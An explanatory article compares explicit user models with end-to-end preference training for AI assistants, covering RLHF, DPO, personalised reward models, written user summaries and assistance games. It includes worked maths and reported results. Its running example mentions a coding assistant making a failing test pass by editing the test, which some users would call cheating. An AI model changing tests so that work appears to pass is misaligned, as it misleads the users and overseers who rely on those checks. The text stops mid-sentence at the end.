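# Explicit user models and end-to-end preference training: two ways for an AI assistant to infer what its user expects

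## What an assistant has to infer about a user, and where the inference can sit

A user model is any representation a computer system holds of its user's goals, beliefs, knowledge or preferences. AI assistants built on large language models (neural networks that learn from text) need to infer these because people seldom write down everything that bears on a good answer. Designers disagree about how the assistant should do this. Some give it a separate user model, which people can read and edit, and have it compute its response from that model. Others use end-to-end preference training, which adjusts the whole system based on comparisons or ratings of its responses and lets any inference about the user form inside the network.

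Suppose a programmer writes "make the failing test pass" to a coding assistant. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with what the code should produce. The assistant can make the test pass by repairing the code or by changing the test. Some programmers believe the test is right, so they expect the assistant to repair the code and would regard an edited test as cheating. Others believe the requirement has changed and expect the assistant to update the test. If it changed the code instead, they would find that it had broken code that worked.

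A goal is a state of affairs a person is trying to bring about. The two kinds of programmer share one, which is software that meets its requirements, with tests that confirm it. They differ in a belief, which is something a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. A preference is a ranking of outcomes or responses, such as liking a small edit better than a rewrite. An expectation is what a user believes the assistant will do and would accept as a correct response, and it depends on both the user's goals and beliefs. Here the programmers' expectations differ only because their beliefs do. A record of which edit each programmer chose would show a difference in preference but not its source. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this point more generally, saying that preferences are orderings that don't represent why a person holds them. A third programmer, who just wants a clean test report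 before a deadline, would also rank the edited test first, but a good assistant would treat that request differently.

Much of what users expect never appears in the request. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a phone assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but may still want emergency contacts to get through. *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* (Kass and Finin, 1989) describes a student who asks a course adviser whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. Smith is not, and the most helpful reply depends on the student's goal. If the student wants to take that course with Smith, the adviser should say that Smith will teach it next year. If the student only wants the course, the adviser should say that Professor Jones is teaching it, and if the student only wants Smith, that Smith is teaching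 something else. An adviser who knows that the student has already taken Expert Systems can rule out the first two goals. Kass and Finin also describe people who make errors in the text editor EMACS because they expect it to work like other editors they have used, a belief that a help system cannot correct if it considers only the errors.

### The two designs as formulas

The end-to-end design learns one rule, which engineers call a policy:

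P(action | history)

The history is everything the assistant has seen so far: messages, files, the results of its own earlier steps. The expression gives the probability of each possible action (editing the test, say) given that history. The explicit design breaks the same quantity into two parts:

P(action | history) = Σₘ P(action | state, m) × P(m | history)

Here m is a possible mental state of the user, such as "believes the requirement has changed". P(m | history) is the probability the assistant gives to m on the evidence so far. The state is the present situation, in this case the code and the test, and P(action | state, m) is the probability that the assistant takes a given action in that state for a user with mental state m. Σₘ adds up the products over every m under consideration. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for helper agents in simulated households.

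To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.8 that the programmer thinks the test is right and 0.2 that the programmer thinks the requirement has changed. It then finds a recent note about a revised specification, which is ten times as likely in the second case. Multiplying the starting probabilities by 1 and 10 gives weights of 0.8 and 2.0, which rescale to about 0.29 and 0.71. If the assistant always repairs the code for the first kind of user and always edits the test for the second, it now edits the test with probability of about 0.71.

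A network trained directly could do the same. Once m is summed out, the right-hand side depends only on the history, so it is a rule from histories to actions, and a large enough network can learn that rule without computing m as a separate quantity. Conversely, the second formula can reproduce any direct policy if m is just a label for the action the network was going to choose, though m then carries no information about the user. It is therefore impossible to tell from the responses alone which design produced them.

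If each P(action | state, m) describes the best response to a known m, the sum gives zero probability to asking about the user's mental state, because an assistant that already knew it would have no reason to ask. A designer who wants the assistant to ask "has the requirement changed?" has to let it plan over all the weighted possibilities together, so that it can weigh the risk of a wrong edit against the small inconvenience of asking.

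The two designs can in principle behave identically, so a separate user model has to be justified by something other than the behaviour it makes possible. It might make good behaviour easier to learn, in which case developers could discard it after training. It might improve the responses of real networks, which have limited data and capacity, in which case the assistant needs it when answering. Or it might let people check the system, which could be worthwhile even if no response changed. Evidence for one of these uses is not evidence for the others.

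### Four properties of an explicit model

A user model may be called "explicit" because the system stores it separately, people can read it, the response depends on it, or it persists between conversations. A design can have some of these properties without the others. Kass and Finin stress keeping the model in a separate module, rather than spreading its information throughout the system, because the same model can then serve several purposes, such as supporting a dialogue or classifying a new user.

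| Design | Separate | Readable | Response depends on it | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities over a user's goals, computed afresh for each task | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Written profile that the assistant is free to ignore | yes | yes | not assured | yes |
| User vector: a learned list of numbers that stands for one person | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Information in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a conversation | no | only with a trained tool | often | no |

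The written profile is the easiest of these to overrate, because it can be inaccurate and the agent may not act on it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) followed proposed arrangements from a conversation into an agent's memory and then into its later actions. When the user had explicitly agreed, 75% of retained memories recorded the arrangement as a general preference of the user, compared with 35% when the user had carried on with the activity without agreeing. The agents acted on the arrangement in 43% and 31% of cases respectively, and the second figure was no higher than when the user had not taken up the proposal. The memories were also sometimes inaccurate. One memory system, LangMem, stored a standing preference about as often when the user had not taken up the proposal (0.77) as when the user had carried on without agreeing (0.79). *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied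 Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an assistant recognises that a user is unaware of a risk but does not predict that the user will run into it.

A network can hold usable information about its user in its activations, with no separate store, and people can add a means of reading it later. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They took language models with fixed weights and trained a small tool to compress their activations into 128 numbers, enough to reproduce each model's answers to multiple-choice questions about its user. They could then alter those numbers and write them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, against 21% when they steered the raw activations and 13% for a random change of the same size.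 The edit was far from precise, since it also changed an average of 37% of answers about other attributes. These percentages cover only answers to questions about the user. For ordinary responses, the paper gives illustrations, such as a changed film recommendation. The thirteen attributes it studied, which include education and trust in AI, are also quite different from a belief about one particular test.

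### Why a reward model does not count

Standard preference training does build one separate network, the reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a score. It is fitted to comparisons that human raters made, so it models what those raters chose on average rather than what people want.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, since developers pool the comparisons anonymously. Suppose 80% of raters assume that a failing test is right and prefer repaired code, while the other 20% assume and prefer the opposite. Under the usual statistical model, in which the odds of choosing one response over another grow exponentially with the difference in score, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2),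 about 1.39, in favour of repairing the code. The scores are the same for every user who sends that request without further context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are more than two possible responses, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average probability of beating the alternatives. This ranking depends on how often a response wins, regardless of how much was at stake. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but those who depend on the grant lose a great deal. The paper proposes estimating a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide spread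 is a sign that raters disagree, but the assistant cannot tell from it which raters the present user resembles.

A reward model's scores depend on the conversation. If the programmer mentions a new specification, raters who read that will favour the edited test, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. A policy trained on such scores can learn to use the same cue. Any inference about this user then happens in the policy, and the reward model has no term for m.

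The worry about averages is older than preference training. Kass and Finin wrote in a footnote that a generic model that every user refines a little would converge on the "average user" after many sessions. Rich argued in *Users are individuals* (1983) that people often differ too much for a model of the typical user to suffice.

### From Grundy to language-model assistants

Rich had by then built an alternative called Grundy, which recommended novels and is described in Rich (1979), *User Modeling via Stereotypes*. Grundy asked new readers for their name and a few words describing themselves, and used these to activate stereotypes, which are clusters of traits that tend to go together. The name "John" activated a stereotype for men, which predicted a taste for suspense and fast plots. Grundy stored each conclusion with a value, a confidence rating and the reasons for it, so that later evidence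 could overrule a weak guess. This record had all four properties, since it was separate, readable, in use and long-term. Rich called it an "implicit" model because the system inferred it from the user's behaviour and did not ask the user to construct it. In the present debate, "implicit" refers instead to where the information sits.

Kobsa's 2001 review, *Generic User Modeling Systems*, traces the field to work on dialogue in the late 1970s by Rich and by Allen, Cohen and Perrault. From the mid-1980s, developers increasingly made the user model a separate component. Almost all the research systems of the early 1990s were "mentalistic", meaning that they represented the user's knowledge, beliefs and goals, and treated behaviour only as evidence for them. One of them, DOPPELGÄNGER, let users inspect and edit their own models. Kobsa names only one of these systems that seems to have been used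 outside the institution that built it. The commercial systems of the late 1990s mostly went straight from observed actions to adaptations, without representing the interests or plans behind those actions. They suited online shops, because comparing a customer with similar customers works well for taste in music or clothes, while reconstructing that taste step by step works poorly. Kobsa objected that assumptions left implicit could not be reused for other purposes.

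Dialogue researchers continued to work on the older approach. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (2023) describes TRAINS and TRIPS, two systems from James Allen's group that treated conversation as planning towards a shared goal. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) called for a return to programs that reason about users' beliefs, goals and intentions. Language models then changed the debate, because a single network could handle vague requests without a separate component for this reasoning.

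Among those who still want one, Gena, in *Mind Modeling*, a workshop paper of 2026, takes a position of principle: personalisation should rest on explicit, revisable hypotheses about what the user believes, intends, feels and knows. Two equations express it:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, Eₜ, sₜ)

aₜ = π(mₜ, sₜ, cₜ)

Here mₜ is the current set of hypotheses about the user, Eₜ is new evidence, sₜ is the system's internal state and cₜ is the context. U revises the hypotheses and π selects the action aₜ. Eₜ is not in the second equation, so new evidence is meant to affect the action through the hypotheses. Gena's example is a care robot whose elderly user hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. The user may believe they have taken it, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. The robot keeps all three possibilities open and asks gently, whereas a profile that recorded "low adherence" would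 have settled the question too early.

Gena argues for this design mainly because the system can explain its actions, justifying each by pointing to the hypothesis behind it. That holds only if π really uses the hypotheses, and the experiment on agents' memories gives some reason to doubt that it does. Gena also warns of over-interpretation, intrusion on privacy and unwarranted confidence, and acknowledges that the paper offers no empirical validation.

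*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives engineering reasons for modelling the user in a separate agent. It pairs a coding agent with a second agent that maintains a persistent model of the developer, so that each can specialise and the long record of past sessions does not distract the first from the code. On a benchmark with simulated users and past sessions, the pair solved 59.7% of tasks, against 18.1% for an agent without user modelling (the paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%). The gap is large either way, but it combines the benefit of consulting past sessions with the benefit of giving that work to a separate agent.

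Some critics of preference training do not want to replace it with a user model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target and proposes standards that suit an assistant's social role and that the people affected would negotiate. On that view, the failing test also raises the question of what a good coding assistant ought to do, whatever this user expects.

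Support for end-to-end training comes largely from practice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while controlling side effects, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out intended values and behaviour that the company uses in training. Both documents describe conduct towards users in general and leave the trained model to work out what a particular user means. One argument for this is that nobody has to decide in advance which mental states matter, or label them. Even Zhang and colleagues, who favour explicit hypotheses, call reliable labels extremely difficult and costly to collect. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) applies the idea to personalisation. It trains a model to reason over the entire record of past conversations and rewards answers that fit the user's preferences. The model needs no profile,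 but it has to reread a record that grows with every conversation, so the paper then uses a more compact memory.

Some designs fall between the two schools. The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) learns to predict the user's reply to a draft and revises the draft before sending it if the predicted reply suggests the user is unhappy. With the failing test, the assistant would predict the reply "why did you touch the test?" and undo its edit before responding. It does not yet use the prediction earlier, when deciding whether to ask the programmer before making the edit.

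## How preference training teaches a model what users expect

The standard form of end-to-end preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to a policy

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the choices to the scores:

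P(A beats B | x) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the request with the conversation so far, r is the score, and σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 0.73 probability of being chosen. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

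The second stage adjusts the policy to earn higher scores without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the responses y that the policy π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference.

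This problem has an exact solution. For a single request, the objective equals −β times the average of

ln[ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

Apart from a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between π and the distribution proportional to the denominator. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

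where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, a slight difference in score becomes a large difference in probability. Without any penalty, only the highest-scoring response would survive, however unreliable its score. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, set the penalty to zero when they trained a small policy against each of six reward models. With one of them, the policy's score for meeting users' needs on arts questions fell from 0.12 before training to below 0.01. They did not run the same training with a penalty, so the missing penalty may not be the cause, but the penalty exists to prevent this kind of collapse.

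Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for A and B, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other:

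P(A beats B | x) = σ( β ln(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β ln(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) )

Developers can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this produces the same π*.

### What the policy learns about the failing test

Suppose 60% of the programmers who write "make the failing test pass" want the code repaired, 40% want the test updated, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405, in favour of repairing the code. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that does either equally often, the odds of a repair are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The policy repairs the code about 98% of the time, so it gives the wrong result to nearly all of the programmers who want the test updated.

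This happens because the policy lacks information about the user, not because it is too sharp. With β = 1, the policy would repair the code 60% of the time, matching the split among users, and would satisfy only 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The sharper policy satisfies almost 60%, and no policy can do better than 60% here if it has to choose an edit.

We can now add a cue, such as whether the repository contains a recent note about a revised specification, and suppose that it points to the right edit 80% of the time for both groups. When the cue points to a repair, 86% of the programmers want one, and the score gap is ln 6, or about 1.79, in favour of the repair. When it points to an update, 73% want the test updated, and the gap is about 0.98 in favour of the update. With β = 0.1, both gaps are large enough that the policy almost always follows the cue. It is now right 80% of the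 time for each group, which is a large gain for the minority but a drop from 98% for the majority. If the cue were right less than 60% of the time, the policy would still favour a repair even when the cue pointed to an update, because most of the programmers in those cases would want a repair.

In this example, the same training that led the policy to ignore the minority teaches it to infer what each programmer expects. This result assumes that programmers judge the responses to their own requests. Suppose instead that hired raters go by their own assumptions, and that 60% of them prefer repaired code whatever the cue. The cue no longer predicts the label, so the policy goes back to repairing the code 98% of the time. Hired raters can replace the programmers only if they read the cue and judge as the programmer would. Not every label has to meet this standard. With these numbers, the policy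 starts to favour updating the test when the cue calls for it once about 31% of labels come from the programmers themselves.

A search engine can cheaply collect preference labels from the searchers themselves. *Leveraging Generative Models for Real-Time Query-Driven Text Summarization in Large-Scale Web Search* (2025) describes a system that showed searchers two summaries of the same page and used their clicks as comparisons for DPO. The paper treats a click as a weak signal and keeps only clear, consistent preferences. Even then, a click shows only which summary attracted the searcher, who may have found later that it left out what they needed.

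PRISM, a public dataset, also has labels from the people who wrote the prompts. About 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses in their own conversations. But hardly any two people rated the same prompt, so it is hard to tell differences between people from differences between prompts. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed several people's opinions of the same responses, so they added labels from language models playing users. This brings back the original difficulty, since the quality of the labels depends on how well the model predicts what each person would have chosen.

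### Why single ratings undervalue a question

The assistant could also ask whether the requirement has changed. Rating one response at a time does little to encourage this, because the rater sees the question next to a finished edit, and the question helps only after the user answers.

Suppose the raters take that later benefit into account. Each group then ranks the edit it wants first, the question second and the wrong edit last. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for repairing the code, 0 for asking and −0.27 for updating the test. With β = 0.1 and all three responses equally likely at the start, the policy asks about 6% of the time. It would ask even less often if raters preferred any finished edit to a question.

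Developers can train on whole conversations, but it matters how they score them. If users only say which of two conversations they preferred, the majority will choose the one in which the assistant repaired the code at once, since it spared them a question. They outvote the minority 60 to 40, although the question would have taken them only a few seconds and the minority got the wrong edit without it. The votes don't record how strongly each user prefers a conversation, which is the same problem Siththaranjan and colleagues found in the Pell Grant example.

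Scoring the outcome instead teaches the policy to ask first in most cases. Suppose the assistant gets 1 point for the right edit and none for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 if the user had to answer a question. Repairing the code at once then earns 0.6 on average, updating the test earns 0.4, and asking first earns 0.9. With the same β, the policy now asks first about 95% of the time. However, a real or simulated user has to answer the question during training, whereas raters can compare stored responses at any time.

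### Adding a variable for the user

Past choices can also show which group a user belongs to. Several methods keep preference training but add a variable z for the user:

P(A beats B | x, z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

If z separated the two groups of programmers, the reward model could score repaired code higher for one group and the updated test higher for the other. The methods below estimate z from a person's earlier behaviour and assume that it carries over to new requests. This assumption fits a preference for short answers better than a belief about one test. A programmer who normally trusts tests may know that this one is out of date, so z is a sensible starting guess, but the assistant still needs the cue.

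In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) represent each user with a vector, z. An encoder network takes a few comparisons made by one person and produces a probability distribution over possible vectors. The reward model receives a vector drawn from this distribution. Training adjusts both networks to predict that person's choices, with a penalty that keeps the distribution close to a fixed prior. The method, variational preference learning (VPL), needs several comparisons from the same person but no name or demographic details. The policy also receives the vector, so it can respond differently to different people.

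Because comparisons reveal only differences in score, the scores can end up on very different scales for different users, which disrupts the training of a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues address this by bounding the scores. The width of the distribution also indicates how uncertain the system's estimate of the user is, which lets the system pick the most informative comparisons. On language tasks, Poddar and colleagues report a 10–25% improvement over earlier methods in predicting users' preferences.

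Shenfeld and colleagues restrict the user variable further. Their method, PReF, gives user i a weighted sum of J shared scores:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y)

Each φ is a base reward, a score that might track formality or length, and each λ is the weight that this user puts on it. A network learns the base rewards from many people's comparisons. Adapting to a new user then requires estimating only a few weights by ordinary logistic regression. On PRISM, using more than six base rewards brought little further improvement. The system selects each new pair of responses for the user to compare so as to reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and 15 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. It then steers the assistant towards high-scoring responses during generation, without changing the assistant's parameters.

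According to the paper, ten responses from a user are enough to infer that user's reward, though its test with real people used 15. Each of 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 comparisons were used to estimate the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 to evaluate the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is good evidence that a few numbers can capture something people care about, particularly since the base rewards came from simulated users. But the simulated users differed in seven attributes such as length, and the study did not test whether the method could infer what someone believed about a task.

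The third option is to write z in words. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their version Preference Learning Using Summarization, or PLUS. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary of no more than 50 or 100 words, and the reward model reads the summary along with each response. There is no correct summary to copy, so the summariser's reward is

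ln σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

where A is the response that the user actually chose. A summary earns more when it helps the reward model predict the choice. Training alternates between the two models, so that the summariser learns what the reward model can use and the reward model learns to read the summaries.

### Vectors and written summaries compared

Nam and colleagues compared these approaches. The table shows the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The second column of figures is for a reward model that received the user's past comparisons in full instead of a summary or vector.

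| Test | No user variable | Past comparisons in full | User vector (VPL) | Written summary (PLUS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets: cats and dogs, as in training | 44.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Pets: birds and rabbits, new at test time | 49.5 | 72.5 | 44.8 | 93.7 |
| UltraFeedback: users who value helpfulness or honesty | 58.1 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 69.4 |
| PRISM: known people, new conversations | 59.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
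| PRISM: new people | 62.9 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 59.7 |

The users in the first three rows are artificial. Half of the pet owners want to read about cats and half about dogs, and the vector learns this perfectly. It fails when the animals change, presumably because it has learned to separate these two groups and cannot represent a preference for rabbits. Written summaries transfer better, and even a summariser with no special training reached 85.8% on the new animals.

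On UltraFeedback, by contrast, putting the user variable into words made little difference without training. The untrained summariser reached 59.9%, and summaries by GPT-4o, a much larger model, gave 59.3%. Training the summariser together with the reward model added about ten points. In the pet experiment, some summaries from an untrained summariser described a user as liking short, factual answers but left out that the user liked cats, which may explain why training helped.

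The last row, which covers people absent from the training data, is the most important for an assistant that will meet strangers. Here the ordering reverses, and the reward model with no user variable beat the vector, the summary and the full record. The best result, 65.3%, came from Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which does not try to identify the user either. Nam and colleagues explain that models that do not identify the user predict the majority's choice and are usually right, while PRISM is too small for the variety of people in it. A reward model given the users' own statements of what they valued reached only 62.3%. These results show that success with artificial users is a poor guide to success with real ones, but the gaps are a few points on one dataset, so they do not show that user variables fail for new people in general.

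The paper's best-known result for new users is more favourable, with GPT-4o's responses beating its default ones 72% of the time when it received a PLUS summary. But the judge was a reward model that relied on users' stated preferences, and a model of that kind had predicted only about 62% of new users' real choices. In another test, which used real choices, a summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting new users' preferences from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without one. The summary may add less when the model reading it already predicts preferences well, although GPT-4.1 did gain about three points on value-laden and controversial conversations with known users.

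Comparisons between vectors and text also depend on the method. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF scored 83% after ten answers from a user and 85% after twenty, while VPL stayed at 80% (the paper describes the measure as a win rate in one place and as ranking accuracy in another). They also compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for an assistant. Responses that followed those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, against 80.2% for PReF with ten comparisons. A language model judged the responses, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, people may show what they like more reliably than they describe it, and a written profile based only on their descriptions would have the same weakness.

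Ma and colleagues built a benchmark to separate personal preference from general quality. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. Each question has two responses, one that covers the list and one that avoids it. Human annotators rated both highly for accuracy and helpfulness, but gave the first almost 5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second about 1.5. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right response 75.94% of the time in its best domain. The models did not see the user's profile, so this score does not measure personalisation. They did better than chance because personal wishes overlap with common sense. For example, one user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which a sensible answer would have included anyway. When Gemini-3-Flash had the list, it was right 98–99% of the time, so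 nearly all the difficulty lies in inferring what the user wants.

Adding a user's past questions to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into a written profile listing the user's likely wishes, which restored the lost accuracy and often raised it further. This supports stating the inference in words, though part of the benefit arises because standard reward models were not trained on such histories. When the researchers trained reward models themselves, profiles usually helped those built on an 8-billion-parameter model and had mixed effects on those built on a 3-billion-parameter one. With profiles, VPL scored lower than plain Bradley-Terry on the smaller model (56–57% against 68–69%) but higher on the larger one (63–71% against 60–62%). The benchmark has only one question per user, so VPL's encoder lacked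 the past comparisons it was designed to use.

Most of these results measure how well a reward model predicts choices, which is only loosely related to how well an assistant trained with it responds. Ma and colleagues found rank correlations of just 0.26 and 0.37 between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the resulting responses, and the older benchmarks they tried did worse. Their comparison covered only six reward models, and the least accurate one led to the second-best responses.

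A design can also combine text and vectors. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes BLUE, a system in which a language model writes a profile of the user and a second model converts it into a vector. The language model gets a reward when that vector lies close to the vector of the next product the user bought or reviewed and far from those of other products. It gets another when it can use the profile to pick out that product in a multiple-choice question. BLUE recommends products and places and was not tested on an assistant's replies. After training on clothing purchases, a recommender that uses only vectors placed the right item in its top ten out of a hundred 53% of the time, against 41% for BLUE. On Google reviews, which neither had trained on, the vector recommender scored 34% and BLUE 48%. As in the pet experiment,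 the system with written profiles transferred better to new subject matter.

Written profiles have the advantage that people can read them. Nam and colleagues suggest that users could edit their summaries, but they did not test this. PReF's weights are easier to interpret than most vectors because GPT-4 could label each base reward from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. People still have to trust that labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" are accurate.

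A readable profile may also leave out a lot. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write user summaries from several kinds of data. When the reward was the probability of the correct prediction, the summaries mostly described the user's activities and omitted most of the other material, because subtler facts barely changed the probability. PLUS uses a similar reward, so its summaries could have the same problem. BLUE's profiles also lost information. On book reviews, a model that read only the profile was off by 1.5 stars on average when predicting the user's rating, compared with 0.9 for one that read the full history. Adding the ten most recent purchases to the profile eliminated this difference.

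A user profile can become less useful to a language model that reads it as text while working just as well for vector search. When Tan and colleagues removed the multiple-choice reward, one of BLUE's two rewards, vector search with the profiles still put the right book in the top ten 52% of the time. But when a language model read the profiles as text, along with recent purchases, it identified the next book 63% of the time instead of 67%.

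## Inferring the user's goal first and choosing the action second

User vectors and written profiles carry over what a person liked before. An assistant can also estimate the user's goal from what the user is doing in the current task and plan its own actions around that estimate. The usual mathematical form of this idea is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016 and describes what it calls the first scalable way to solve such a game.

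### From a game to a planning problem

At each step t the environment is in a state sₜ, the person takes an action aₜᴴ and the assistant takes an action aₜᴿ. The goal, θ, stays fixed. Both players try to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where R is the shared reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person acts knowing the state and θ. The assistant knows only the history hₜ, which consists of the states and both players' actions so far. θ can be anything that settles what counts as success. For a coding task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a set of test cases that the finished program should pass.

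As a game this is circular, since the person's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the assistant's interpretation depends on how the person chooses. A human model breaks the circle. It gives π_H(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability that a person with goal θ takes a given action in a given state. Once the designer fixes this model, the person becomes part of the environment, and θ is the only thing the assistant cannot see. Everything the person does is evidence about θ:

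P(θ | hₜ) ∝ P(θ) × π_H(a₁ᴴ | s₁, θ) × … × π_H(aₜ₋₁ᴴ | sₜ₋₁, θ)

This is the goal posterior. It omits the assistant's own actions because the assistant chose them without knowing θ. The assistant then faces a single-agent planning problem with a hidden quantity, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A good plan in a POMDP can include an action whose only benefit is information, such as asking a question. The formula that averages the best responses to each known mental state leaves such actions out.

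### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant has read the repository and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the programmer wanting the code repaired. The right edit is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0, so repairing the code at once is worth 0.8 on average. If the programmer's answer would show which edit is right, asking first is worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost by interrupting the programmer. The assistant should therefore ask if c is less than 0.2.

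If the best guess is right with probability p, a question is worth asking when the penalty for asking is below 1 − p. This limit rises if a wrong edit does harm. For example, if p is 0.8, a right edit is worth 1 and a wrong edit is worth −1, then repairing the code at once is worth only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a question is worth asking at any penalty below 0.4.

Answers can also be unreliable, for instance when the programmer misreads the question. If the answer is right 90% of the time, following it gives the right edit 90% of the time, so the question is worth 0.1. A question has value only if some answer to it would change the action. If the answer is right less than 80% of the time, a repair remains more probable even after the reply "update the test", so the assistant would make the same edit whatever the reply, and the question is worth nothing.

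### How AssistanceZero works

When there are only a few possible goals, a computer can list them all and update the posterior after every action. Earlier work on assistance games used fewer than twenty goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used the game Minecraft to build a problem with too many goals to list. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The site measures 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the goal, but it needs to know a great deal to help with the final decorations.

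AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network reads the history and has four outputs, or heads:

- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come;
- the goal head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house;
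- the human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The goal head keeps the posterior manageable by storing a table of ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations instead of a list of houses. This loses information about which blocks go together. If a wall is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the table shows an even chance of each at every location in the wall. But the reward adds up block by block, so the table is enough to calculate the expected reward for placing any one block.

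AlphaZero chooses moves by tree search, which means simulating sequences of moves and favouring those that turn out well. In chess the rules give the result of every move. Here the result depends on what the person does and on the unknown goal, so AssistanceZero uses its own predictions of both. Each simulation starts from the present history and takes the assistant's action with the highest value of

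Q(h, aᴿ) + c π(aᴿ | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ))

Q is the action's average result in earlier simulations, π is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of visits, and c is a constant that controls exploration. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the policy head but few visits. The program then samples the person's action from the human-action head, computes the next state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals, weighted by the goal head's probabilities. The goal head computes these probabilities from the history that includes the person's simulated action, so the plan accounts for what the assistant would learn from such actions. When a simulation reaches a history that the search has not visited, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the program updates the averages along the path. After 100 simulations, the assistant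 picks an action at random, with a higher probability for actions that have more visits.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms, averaged over time steps:

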